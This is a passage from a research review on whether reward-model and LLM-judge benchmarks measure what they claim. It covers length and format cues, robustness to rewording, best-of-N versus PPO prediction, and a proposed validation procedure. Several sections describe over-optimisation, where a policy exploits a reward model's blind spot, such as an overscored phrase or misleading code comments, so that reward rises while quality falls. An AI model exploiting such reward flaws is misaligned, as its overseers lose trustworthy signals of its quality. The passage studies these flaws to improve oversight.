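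Trying to remove a cue can reverse it, as happened in RewardBench. Lambert and colleagues limited the length of the chosen responses so that reward models couldn't succeed just by preferring long answers. Chen and colleagues describe the rule as making the chosen response no longer than the rejected one. Lambert and colleagues can't have applied that rule strictly, because the chosen response is longer in 40.3% of pairs, but always picking the shorter response is correct in the other 59.7%. Safety items may contribute to this imbalance, since a refusal is usually shorter than a harmful reply.

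Such a cue can make two benchmarks agree for the wrong reason. Suppose that the shorter answer is right in 60% of pairs on both a mathematics benchmark and a safety benchmark. Two reward models each recognise the right answer in 70% of pairs. In the remaining 30%, one always picks the shorter answer and the other always picks the longer one. Their scores on both benchmarks are

0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 88% and 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 82%.

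The benchmarks rank the two models in the same order even though the models are equally skilled. The six-point difference is about as large as the range of scores among the eight older reward models on RewardBench. If the longer answer were right in 60% of the safety pairs, the models' order on those pairs would be reversed, and the benchmarks would seem to measure conflicting qualities.

It is less clear how often real benchmarks share a cue. RewardBench and RewardBench 2 rank reward models similarly, and surface form predicts 62.4% of the labels on each, but the cues may differ. Chen and colleagues tested whether programs trained on one dataset could predict the labels of another. The label formats allowed this in only two of 20 combinations, where agreement beyond chance was 0.16 and 0.11, well below what the programs achieved on the dataset they were trained on. Most cues in those datasets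 were therefore specific to one dataset, which limits how much agreement a shared cue could create.

### Reward models under rewording

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 controlled edits to RewardBench that should not change which of the two responses is better, such as paraphrases, typos, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code. They then retested ten of the leading reward models and judges from December 2024.

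RewardBench's mathematics pairs are flawed because the right and wrong solutions give their answers in different formats. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, accuracy fell in one case from over 95% to 73%. It would have stayed above 95% if the model had relied only on the mathematics, and fallen close to 0% if it had relied only on the format. The format must therefore have decided the verdict on at least 22% of the pairs.

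The edits also changed the ranking. Of the seven models that score responses separately, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 edits. The leading models had similar original accuracy, so some of these changes may mean little. Some edits were also deliberately misleading. One added the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct code and "# good" to the incorrect code.

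Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For each response, the training minimised

(score − target)² + α × (score − score of the paraphrase)²,

where α sets how much consistency matters. The table compares its accuracy with that of a model trained without the second term.

| RewardBench section | Standard model, original items | Standard model, edited items | Consistent model, original items | Consistent model, edited items |
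|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The standard model scores higher on the original RewardBench items in every section, but the consistent model scores higher on the edited reWordBench items in three of the four, so the two benchmarks would usually lead a developer to choose different models. The consistent model's lower scores on the original items could mean that it relies less on shortcuts or that it has become less sensitive to real differences. A test of invariance can't show which is true, because even a model that guesses at random would look perfectly robust, scoring 50% before and after every edit.

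### Edits that change more than intended

All these experiments depend on changing one quality at a time, which is difficult in ordinary language. Wu and colleagues used a language model to write the paraphrases and checked only a small number by hand. Chen and colleagues had planned to include surface edits that made sentences longer, but the three readers disagreed too often about whether these changed the claim. Some of the added phrases, such as "as is well known", asserted something new. Even after a filter removed such phrases, one reader thought that describing a thing more precisely changed the claim, while the other two almost never did. The invariance of 0.945 therefore covers formatting, formality and word order, but not length, which is the source of one of the best-known biases in judges.

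Filtering out failed edits can create another problem by removing successful ones too. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) examines restaurant reviews that people had edited to change only the opinion of the food or the service. In 89 cases, most human readers saw no change in that opinion. Two language models, used together as a filter, rejected 84% of these failures but also half of the edits that had worked. If such a filter keeps mainly the obvious edits, judges will seem more sensitive than they are.

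Reber and colleagues correct for unwanted changes by rewriting each response twice. In one test, GPT-4o changed whether a film review began with a vowel, which should not affect its score. One review full of typos began with a vowel and scored −7.6. GPT-4o made it begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites lack typos, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero.

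This method gave a much smaller estimated effect of length on several leading reward models than a simple comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from how researchers measured it. OffsetBias, a model trained to avoid such biases, improved on an earlier model less than the simple comparison implied, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

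This doesn't contradict the large style effects in RM-Bench, because the longer versions there also add detail and sometimes Markdown formatting. Rewriting twice assumes that GPT-4o makes the same unwanted changes in both directions. If GPT-4o corrected factual mistakes when lengthening an answer but not when shortening one, the comparison would still mix the effects of length and accuracy.

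## Whether benchmark scores predict results in use

A developer who picks the reward model with the higher benchmark score hopes to get a better chatbot. A test has criterion validity to the extent that its scores predict an outcome that matters in its own right (the criterion), such as the quality of the chatbot. For example, a university entrance exam has criterion validity if applicants with higher marks go on to do better in their courses.

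Reward models have several uses, and good performance means something different in each. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot doesn't change, and the reward model only has to rank a good answer first. Reinforcement learning is more demanding because the chatbot shifts towards whatever scores well. The sizes of the scores therefore matter, and the reward model soon has to score answers unlike the ones it scored at the start.

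A judge that makes mistakes on single answers can still rank whole systems correctly if those mistakes affect every system alike. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on 30% of answers, regardless of which system wrote them. Two systems with true success rates of 60% and 50% would then have measured rates of 54% and 50%, which keeps them in the right order.

The remaining criterion is resistance to over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while real quality falls. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are right, 49% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% are wrong but contain a phrase that the reward model scores above everything else. The reward model ranks all the other answers correctly. On pairs of one right and one wrong answer it would be 98% accurate, because the phrase appears in only 2% of the wrong answers. The chance that best-of-N picks a right answer is 0.99^N − 0.49^N:

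| Number of candidates (N) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer picked | 50% | 74% | 90% | 92% | 72% | 8% |

When a reward model picks from more candidate answers, the average score of its pick rises, even if the pick is a worse answer. PPE Correctness can detect this failure because it measures the correctness of the picks for up to 32 candidates. On its coding problems, Frick and colleagues found that many reward models picked worse answers as the number of candidates grew.

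### The first end-to-end tests

Malik and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xueru Wen and colleagues that explored whether accuracy on reward model benchmarks is related to later performance. The most direct test that year came from Frick and colleagues, who used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama first wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers used its top-ranked answer to each prompt as the chosen response and a random answer from its ranking as the rejected one. They then trained a copy on each set of pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the trained models in six days.

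The nine chatbots' Elo ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, and the untrained chatbot's rating was 1178. The 44-point gap means the best of the nine would beat the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced chatbots rated slightly below the untrained one, although the margins of error overlap.

Accuracy on human votes predicted these ratings best. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the ratings. It rose to 0.80 when they scored each reward model by its weaker prompt categories instead of its average, perhaps because a chatbot in training can exploit any weak spot. PPE also measures how well a reward model ranks 20 chatbots, but this measure had almost no correlation with the ratings. RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the ratings.

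These results are suggestive at best. With nine models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures. Their main chart covers 74 combinations of measure and subject, and if these were independent and unrelated to the ratings, about four would still pass the usual test of significance. The negative result for RewardBench may be due to the choice of reward models. The researchers picked ones that already did well on it, and a correlation is hard to detect within a narrow range of scores.

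Another problem is that PPE Preference and the outcome it predicts both consist of votes from Chatbot Arena. If the site's visitors like a certain style, a reward model that gives that style higher scores will do well on the benchmark, and a chatbot trained with it will win votes. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for style, the correlations with PPE Preference fell slightly, while those with PPE Correctness didn't change.

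Zhou and colleagues, who built RMB, judged benchmarks by how well they predict best-of-N results. They had reward models pick the best of five answers to questions from three outside tests, which covered general ability, difficult requests and resistance to harmful prompts. RMB predicted the results better than RewardBench, which predicted them poorly. Within RMB, best-of-N lists generally predicted the results better than pairs, which Zhou and colleagues take as a reason to prefer lists.

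That last claim has a weak basis, because the two formats rank models in almost the same order. The test covered only models that output a score, and RMB's leaderboard lists eight of those. For each trait, the pair and list rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent models, which can change a rank correlation among eight models by at most 0.17. Lists also have the same format as best-of-N, the outcome tested, which could give them an advantage there that wouldn't carry over to training.

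### Good at selecting, bad at training

Malik and colleagues tested the same benchmarks against both uses. For best-of-N, an early version of the chatbot Tulu 3 8B wrote 16 answers to each question in seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected, and the factual accuracy section was the best predictor.

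The high correlation applies to chatbots whose answers vary in quality. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger chatbots, but these got so many of their 16 answers right that it made little difference which one the reward model chose.

For reinforcement learning, they trained the same early Tulu chatbot with 17 of the reward models, using a common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Each run took two days on 16 GPUs, whereas scoring a reward model of this size on RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes. The table shows five of the 17. Before PPO, the chatbot averaged 54.1 on the same tests used afterwards.

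| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Early Tulu 3 8B | Skywork and Tulu | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Early Tulu 3 8B | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Early Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Early Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

The reward model in the first row scores highest of all 17 on RewardBench 2 and on best-of-16, but training with it improved the chatbot by only 0.4 points. The model in the last row scores almost 23 points lower on RewardBench 2, yet training with it improved the chatbot by 6.1 points.

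Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between some reward models and the chatbot being trained. Three of the 17 reward models were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rather than a Tulu model, and two others were trained only on Skywork prompts, while the PPO runs used Tulu prompts. All five performed worse than the nine reasonably accurate models that matched the chatbot in both respects. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own chatbot, instead of downloading the reward model.

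The mismatch can be subtle, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same pretrained Llama model. But the evidence about base models comes from three reward models and one chatbot. Malik and colleagues didn't train a Llama chatbot with the same reward models to see whether those built on Tulu would then do worse.

They also published the 17 models' scores on four other benchmarks. The rank correlations below come from those figures.

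| Benchmark | Best-of-16, 17 models | PPO, 17 models | PPO, 9 good matched models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.73 | −0.07 | −0.22 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.79 | −0.04 | −0.33 |
| RM-Bench | 0.84 | 0.07 | −0.23 |
| PPE Preference | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| PPE Correctness | 0.84 | 0.02 | −0.44 |

All five benchmarks predict best-of-16 results well and PPO results hardly at all. The negative values in the last column mean little, because the nine chatbots finished within 1.2 points of each other. Among reward models matched to the chatbot, once a model was reasonably good, a better one made no visible difference. The benchmarks do identify very bad reward models. The three low-scoring matched models that Malik and colleagues included gave the worst results of the matched group, and one lowered the chatbot's score from 54.1 to 38.0.

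### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

The reward models built on Llama Instruct were the best of the 17 at picking from the answers the Tulu chatbot gave before training, so something must have gone wrong during training. Malik and colleagues point to a possible factor that Razin and colleagues identified in 2025, which is how much a reward model's scores vary across the chatbot's answers to the same prompt. The result of training depends on this variation as well as on the reward model's accuracy.

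Suppose a chatbot gives an excellent answer (quality 1), a fair one (0.8) or a poor one (0), each a third of the time. Its average quality is 0.60. Reward model A scores these answers 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, which ranks them correctly. Reward model B scores them 0.8, 1.0 and 0, which ranks the fair answer above the excellent one.

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each step changes an answer's log-probability, before rescaling, in proportion to

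probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward).

With model A, all rewards are within 0.01 of the average, so the chatbot barely changes. With a step size of 1, its quality rises by about 0.001 in the first step, compared with 0.054 for model B, almost 50 times as much.

More steps would help A if nothing held the chatbot back, but PPO usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original chatbot. With a penalty of strength β, the best the chatbot can do is to give each answer with a probability proportional to

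original probability × e^(reward ÷ β).

The table uses β = 0.05, the main setting in Malik and colleagues' experiments.

| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Standard deviation of the rewards | 0.008 | 0.43 |
| Quality with best-of-3 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Quality after training | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Model A is better for best-of-3, which depends only on the order of the scores, and model B is better for training. A benchmark that counts correctly ordered pairs would favour A.

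Multiplying A's scores by 50 would make it the better teacher without changing its accuracy, and some training methods rescale rewards automatically. But using one multiplier for all prompts can't help a reward model that separates answers widely on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

The variation also depends on the chatbot. Suppose a stronger chatbot never gives the poor answer and splits its replies evenly between the other two, for an average quality of 0.90. Training it with model B raises its average reward from 0.90 to almost 1.00 but lowers its average quality to 0.80, which is over-optimisation. Model B improves the weaker chatbot but makes this one worse, so no score for the reward model alone could predict both results.

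Malik and colleagues don't report how much the rewards varied in the runs with Llama-based reward models, so it is unknown whether low variation explains why those models failed. They repeated the runs with a penalty about a third weaker, which should help if the rewards vary too little, but the gap remained.

### Two newer benchmarks

Two benchmarks from 2026 make stronger claims about predicting use. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can rank several answers by how well they follow detailed instructions. To validate the benchmark, Wen, Niu and colleagues generated eight answers to each of 300 new instructions from a chat platform, and people checked every answer against a list of requirements. Fifteen judges, three of them reward models, then picked the best answer to each instruction. The criterion was the share of requirements that the picked answers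 met.

Wen and colleagues report that their benchmark, IF-RewardBench, predicts this outcome better than three older ones. The rank correlation calculated from their published scores is 0.95 for IF-RewardBench, 0.81 for LLMBar, 0.80 for the instruction-following section of RewardBench 2 and 0.74 for IFBench. Excluding the four judges that picked best narrows the range of ability, but IF-RewardBench still leads, with a correlation of 0.89 compared with 0.59 to 0.70 for the others.

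Part of the lead probably exists because the same procedure for listing and checking requirements produced both the benchmark's labels and the criterion. The differences in outcome are also small. The worst judge's picks met 79.6% of the requirements and the best judge's met 85.7%, with 11 of the 15 judges within three points of each other.

*Personalized RewardBench* concludes, on much weaker evidence, that its scores predict best-of-16 selection and PPO results better than two earlier benchmarks of personal preferences do. The rank correlations are only 0.26 and 0.37, each computed from six reward models, three from Skywork and three from the InternLM2 series. With so few models, the 95% intervals run from roughly −0.7 to 0.9.

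Most of the shortfall comes from InternLM2-1.8B, which has the lowest benchmark score of the six models but ranks second on both outcomes. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. There is no good reason to leave it out, but a result that changes this much with one model can't support a conclusion in either direction.

The benchmark's most impressive figures, 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for PPO, are NDCG scores, which give extra weight to the top of a ranking. With six models, the best model accounts for more than half of the total credit. The high values therefore mainly show that the benchmark ranked InternLM2-7B first, which a random ranking would do one time in six.

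The raw results are more informative about over-optimisation. The experiment used a chatbot with only 0.5 billion parameters and didn't penalise it for drifting from its starting point. Best-of-16 improved on the untrained chatbot for all six reward models in all three subject areas. PPO made the chatbot worse in seven of those 18 cases. With InternLM2-20B as the reward model, its score on arts and entertainment questions fell from 0.123 to 0.007. The paper doesn't report whether the rewards rose during these runs, so over-optimisation is a likely but not certain explanation.

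### Judges that rank agents

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judges rank whole systems, in this case AI agents that carry out tasks on an Android phone, such as finding the nearest car park. Each judge decides whether an agent has completed its task. People labelled 931 recorded attempts as successes or failures. The researchers combined six ways of prompting a judge with five language models to make 30 judges, and used each to estimate success rates for four agents on six sets of tasks.

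The most accurate judge agreed with the human labels on 90.9% of attempts, and its ranking of the 24 success rates correlated at 0.97 with the ranking from human labels. Among the 30 judges, the more accurate ones tended to rank the agents better, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

Precision, the share of attempts a judge calls successful that really were, had no relation to ranking quality (0.00). A strict judge can have high precision and still reject many real successes, and if it does so more often for some agents than for others, its ranking suffers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured accuracy and ranking quality on the same attempts, so a judge that happened to suit those attempts would score well on both. As a partial check, they chose the best judge on five sets of tasks and tested it on the sixth. On average, it was 2.2 percentage points less accurate than the best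 judge on the sixth set.

They also trained an agent with four different reward sources. One was a program that checks the phone's state. The other three were judges that used the same prompting method with different language models, one of which (GPT-5.2) was not among the original five.

| | Checking program | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's success rate after training | 54.6% | 45.4% | 42.6% | 39.9% |
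| Accuracy of the reward source | 94.6% | 92.2% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| Precision | 98.6% | 86.9% | 93.7% | 80.2% |
| Successes recognised | 87.2% | 93.6% | 75.6% | 93.6% |

Agents trained with more accurate reward sources performed better, but a random ordering of the four agents would fit that pattern one time in 12. The checking program was used both to train one of the agents and to measure the final success rates, which may have given that agent an advantage.

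GPT-5.2 and Qwen are equally accurate, but the last two columns show that GPT-5.2 makes fewer false claims of success and trained a better agent. This makes sense, because a false claim of success rewards the agent for failing. On the full set of tasks, the difference between the agents disappears if they are compared at the end of training instead of at their best point, so Wang and colleagues call it suggestive. If the difference holds up, precision (the share of claimed successes that are real) matters for training a system but not for ranking several, and which of two judges is better would depend on whether it is used for training or ranking.

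### Who does the validating

In all six cases, the builders of a benchmark also tested whether it predicts anything, and they chose the criterion.

| Builders | Models compared | Criterion | What the benchmark shares with the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 reward models | Votes on chatbots trained with DPO | Votes from the same website |
| Zhou and colleagues | Reward models only | Best of 5 | List format |
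| Malik and colleagues | 113, and 17 for PPO | Best of 16, PPO | Skills such as mathematics, but no prompts |
| Wen and colleagues | 15 judges | Best of 8 | Procedure for checking answers |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 6 reward models | Best of 16, PPO | Lists of each user's wishes |
| Wang and colleagues | 30 judges, and 4 reward sources for training | Ranking of agents, training | The recorded attempts, for ranking |

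This can happen without bad faith. A builder who thinks that following instructions is important will naturally design both the benchmark and its validation around instructions. But the comparison with older benchmarks is then uneven, because only the new one was designed with that criterion in mind. RewardBench did badly in both 2024 tests, each run by the builders of a competing benchmark. Its scores have a correlation of 0.73 with best-of-16 results in Malik and colleagues' data, though that group built RewardBench's successor and includes some of its original researchers. Their 17 models also vary far more in quality than those in the 2024 tests.

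### If two benchmarks predict different outcomes

A benchmark that predicts best-of-N selection and one that predicts success in PPO could both be valid for their purposes and still disagree, because the outcomes themselves disagree. Across Malik and colleagues' 17 reward models, best-of-16 and PPO results have a rank correlation of only 0.14. If each benchmark had a correlation of 0.8 with its own outcome, and the rest of the variation in its scores was unrelated to anything else, the two benchmarks would have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.14 × 0.8, or 0.09. That low correlation could be mistaken for evidence that at least one of them was flawed.

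For the same reason, no single benchmark could predict both outcomes well. If a benchmark has correlations a and b with two outcomes, and the outcomes have a correlation c with each other, then b can't exceed

ac + √((1 − a²)(1 − c²)).

With a = 0.9 and c = 0.14, the limit is 0.56. A benchmark that correlated equally with both outcomes could have a correlation of at most 0.75 with each. An average of the two benchmarks would be subject to the same limit, so a developer would do better to choose the one that fits the intended use.

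The evidence so far doesn't support one reasonable explanation for why reward model benchmarks disagree, which is that some predict how well a reward model selects responses and others predict how well it works in training. That would require a pair of benchmarks in which each one predicts an outcome that the other misses. In the only data that cover several benchmarks and both uses, all five predict best-of-16 results and none predicts PPO results, so this explanation can't account for their disagreements.

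Better benchmark items may not fix the failure on PPO, either. If training results depend on how well a reward model fits a particular chatbot, two developers with different chatbots could get opposite rankings of the same reward models, and both rankings would be correct. The value of 0.14 also depends on this fit. Among the 12 reward models that matched the chatbot, best-of-16 and PPO results have a rank correlation of 0.54, so the two uses conflict much less for a developer who has already ruled out mismatched models.

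## How to validate a benchmark suite for oversight models

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) collects 730 recommendations on AI evaluation from 52 studies. But a benchmark builder can follow good advice on every benchmark and still end up with a suite whose scores can't be compared.

### What the existing advice would catch

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% came with evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. These figures are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). The table pairs each of the review's eight recommendations with faults in reward model benchmarks that following it could have caught.

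| Recommendation | Fault |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | "Safety" benchmarks that assume different refusal policies |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Boxed answers that give away the winner in RewardBench's mathematics pairs |
| Use representative items | JudgeBench questions chosen because GPT-4o answers them inconsistently |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The wrong answer about the hawk's prey, which JudgeBench took from an older test |
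| Prepare for contamination | A Skywork model that agrees with most of the wrong labels |
| Use statistics to compare models | Rankings of reward models that differ by less than the margin of error |
| Analyse errors | "Correct" responses in RM-Bench that don't answer the question |
| Justify validity | Choosing a reward model for training by scores that don't predict training results |

All eight recommendations apply to one benchmark at a time, so following them would not reveal that trait and label source vary together across the main benchmarks.

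Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish four levels that help in interpreting disagreement between benchmarks: everything people might mean by a word such as "privacy", an explicit definition, the instruments (items, labels and scoring rules), and the resulting scores. They argue that AI researchers often go from the first level to the third without writing an explicit definition. If two benchmarks share a definition and still disagree by more than chance, at least one instrument is faulty. If they have no shared definition, the disagreement could come from the instruments, the definitions or both. For example, two scorers that disagree about whether a general explanation of data breaches is unsafe may each be applying their own definition correctly.

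*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), like Kane, starts from the claim someone wants to make. Suppose a reward model does well on PPE Correctness. The claim that it will pick correct answers to similar questions requires evidence that the items cover such questions and that the result holds in other settings. The claim that it will improve a company's chatbot requires evidence that scores predict this outcome. The claim that it recognises sound reasoning is about a construct, so it also requires evidence of convergent and discriminant validity. A benchmark can support the first claim without supporting the last, so an imperfect benchmark can still be useful under this approach.

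Norman and colleagues propose a five-step "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" for judges. The developer should correct for chance when measuring the judge's agreement with the labels, swap the order of the answers to measure position bias, and repeat the test at least three times. The developer should also use at least two benchmarks, one with preference labels and one with correctness labels. If the judge's repeatability is above 0.95, the last step is to check that the judge doesn't favour either position by more than 60 to 40.

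The protocol would catch consistent but biased judges such as Qwen 3 8B. It would miss a judge that favors longer answers, because swapping the order of answers doesn't change their length. Norman and colleagues play down this bias because they found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. That result is surprising on MT-Bench, where surface features predict about two-thirds of the human votes and the judges usually agree with those votes. A separate test for length therefore still seems worthwhile. The two benchmarks also differ in trait and label source, so if a judge does well on only one, the developer learns that its rank doesn't carry over but can't tell why.

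*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026) offers 45 questions for documenting a judge, including whether the developer changed the criteria after tuning the judge and when the tuning stopped. The answers could reveal that someone adjusted a judge until it agreed with the labels, but complete documentation doesn't guarantee that a judge is good.

### An eight-step procedure

To validate a whole suite, a builder could combine this advice with the tests that psychologists use:

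1. State the intended use and define each trait in writing.
2. Audit the labels.
3. Label each trait in at least two independent ways.
4. Choose reward models and judges from unrelated families.
5. Estimate how reliable each test is for those models.
6. Compare the correlations with thresholds set in advance.
7. Edit responses to find out what changes the scores.
8. Check the suite's predictions on new models.

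Nobody seems to have done all of this for reward models, so the following design is a proposal. Its sizes depend on assumptions that a pilot study should check.

### Three traits and three label sources

Suppose developers will use the suite to choose a reward model for best-of-N selection. The traits are the ability to recognise correct mathematics, factual accuracy and obedience to precise instructions. Preference is excluded because it has no answer key, so it can't be combined with all three label sources.

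The first label source is an answer key, reference text or program, the second is a group of people with relevant knowledge, and the third is a panel of language models. Labels from all three follow the same written definition. For mathematics, this might be "the final answer is correct", since an answer key can't check the reasoning. The people and the panel don't see the key.

This gives nine tests, one for each combination of trait and label source. For each trait, the builder draws the pairs for all three tests from a common pool, with the same writers and the same balance of styles, so that the tests differ only in who or what labels them. Each test needs its own pairs, because a reward model that happened to do well on a shared set would do well on all three tests, and the label sources would seem to agree more than they do. A further 100 pairs per trait, labelled by all three sources,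 would show directly how often the labels conflict.

The language models on the panel should be unrelated to each other and to the models under test. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compares labels from a rule-based system with labels from a judge. The two sets of labels agree on 350 of 443 pairs, but both depend on the same language model, which may account for part of the agreement.

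The audit also needs more than one arbiter. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors in the test labels of HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human preferences. At least two of three models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed only 38. In the proposed suite, people would inspect every pair on which most of the strongest models reject the label, and would correct or remove bad items before anyone looked at the effect on the ranking.

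### How many items and models

The number of items depends on how much the models differ. If a typical reward model gets 75% of pairs right, the error variance of a test with n pairs is 1,875/n, in squared percentage points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of five points, their variance is 25, and a test with 300 pairs has a reliability of

25 ÷ (25 + 1,875/300) = 0.80.

Nine tests of 300 pairs, plus the 300 pairs with all three kinds of label, make 3,000 pairs, which is realistic given that RewardBench 2 has 1,865 items. For a group of similar reward models whose scores have a standard deviation of only three points, each test would need about 830 pairs to reach the same reliability. No practical number of items can settle every close comparison. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for tabular data, includes a proof that as two benchmarks grow, their agreement eventually depends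 only on the two models that are hardest to tell apart. A suite should therefore report such models as tied.

The builder can check the assumed reliability by splitting each test into random halves and correlating the models' scores on the two halves. A correlation of r implies a reliability of 2r/(1 + r) for the full test, so a correlation of 0.67 implies a reliability of 0.80. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) similarly uses repeated random halves to estimate the reliability of human ratings of chatbots.

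The number of models is harder to justify. According to *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), Perlitz and colleagues advise using at least ten models to compare benchmarks. A standard analysis of variance shows that ten is too few to separate traits from methods.

In the earlier invented example where traits dominate, strengths on particular traits account for 48% of the variation in scores, strengths under particular label sources for 16%, and error for 20%. With three traits and three label sources, the analysis produces one quantity for traits, with an expected value of 20 + 3 × 48 = 164, and one for label sources, with an expected value of 20 + 3 × 16 = 68. The logarithm of the ratio of these expected values is 0.88, and the standard error of its estimate from n independent models is about √(2/(n − 1)). The table gives the resulting chance of showing, at the usual 5%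 level, that traits matter more than label sources.

| Independent models | 10 | 20 | 27 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting the difference | 46% | 77% | 89% | 97% |

Real models are related, so the design needs more of them than the table shows. Forty reward models could come from 20 base-model families, with two models per family, each trained on different preference data. If results within a family correlate at 0.5, a cautious correction divides 40 by 1.5, giving the equivalent of about 27 independent models. The builder would probably have to train some of the models to get this variety.

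Forty judges would go into a separate analysis, because mixing them with reward models can create or hide correlations. Even these sample sizes are enough to detect only a large difference between the effects of traits and label sources. If traits accounted for 25% of the variation, label sources for 15% and error for 30%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 140 independent models.

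### Noise, different traits or method

Before scoring any models, the builder should write down what would count as success. For example, each test should have a reliability of at least 0.8, and tests of the same trait with different label sources should correlate at 0.7 or more after correction for noise. Traits should also account for more of the variation than label sources, with a 95% interval that excludes equality. These thresholds are partly a matter of judgement, and setting them in advance prevents the builder from choosing them to suit the results.

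The conclusions should also hold when any one family of models is removed. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether AI can predict the effects of changes at companies, shows why such checks matter. Its ranking of 12 models correlated at 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, and it met all five criteria set in advance. Leaving out two changes at US banks lowered the correlation to 0.73, which still met the criterion, but a reader who saw only 0.92 would have trusted the result too much.

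The next table uses invented average correlations to show four patterns that the reward models' scores might produce. The two middle columns reuse the earlier example in which traits or methods dominate.

| What two tests share | Mostly noise | Different traits | Method | One general skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait and label source | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Trait only | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
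| Label source only | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.72 |

The correlations in the first column are all low, but so is the reliability, at 0.30. Dividing the correlations by 0.30 gives 0.83 to 0.90, so the tests would agree well if they were longer. The remedy is to add items, or to use a more varied set of models if that fits the intended use.

In the second column, the disagreement between traits is real, and the suite should keep it. In the third, the label source has the largest effect, so adding items would only measure that effect more precisely. The builder should examine the 100 pairs per trait that all three sources labelled, find out which source departs from the definition, and correct that source's labels. In the last column, the trait and the label source both make little difference, and a single test would rank the models nearly as well as all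 nine.

Real results will probably be mixed. The mathematics score might pass validation while the factual accuracy score fails because people's judgments of accuracy don't match the answer keys. The builder could then publish the mathematics score and withhold the accuracy score until the labels are fixed. Publishing every model's verdict on every item would let other researchers check such decisions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for this practice, and Desai and colleagues have released such data for chatbots.

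### Edits and outcomes

Controlled edits can then test what causes the scores. For each trait, the builder could take another 100 responses and make two versions of each, one with a single mistake and one with a harmless change in presentation. Among the 40 reward models, those that score highest on the suite should also be the best at detecting the mistakes. If they are instead the most sensitive to presentation, the suite measures the wrong thing, even if its tests agree with each other.

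The last step is to test the suite on reward models that weren't used to build it, preferably ones released later. This takes little compute for best-of-N but a lot for training. If the PPO runs took as much compute as Malik and colleagues' did, testing 12 reward models would take about 9,200 GPU-hours. If the scores of those 12 correlated at 0.8 with the training results, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.4 to 0.9. This would show that the suite predicts training results to some degree, but not that it predicts them better than a rival.

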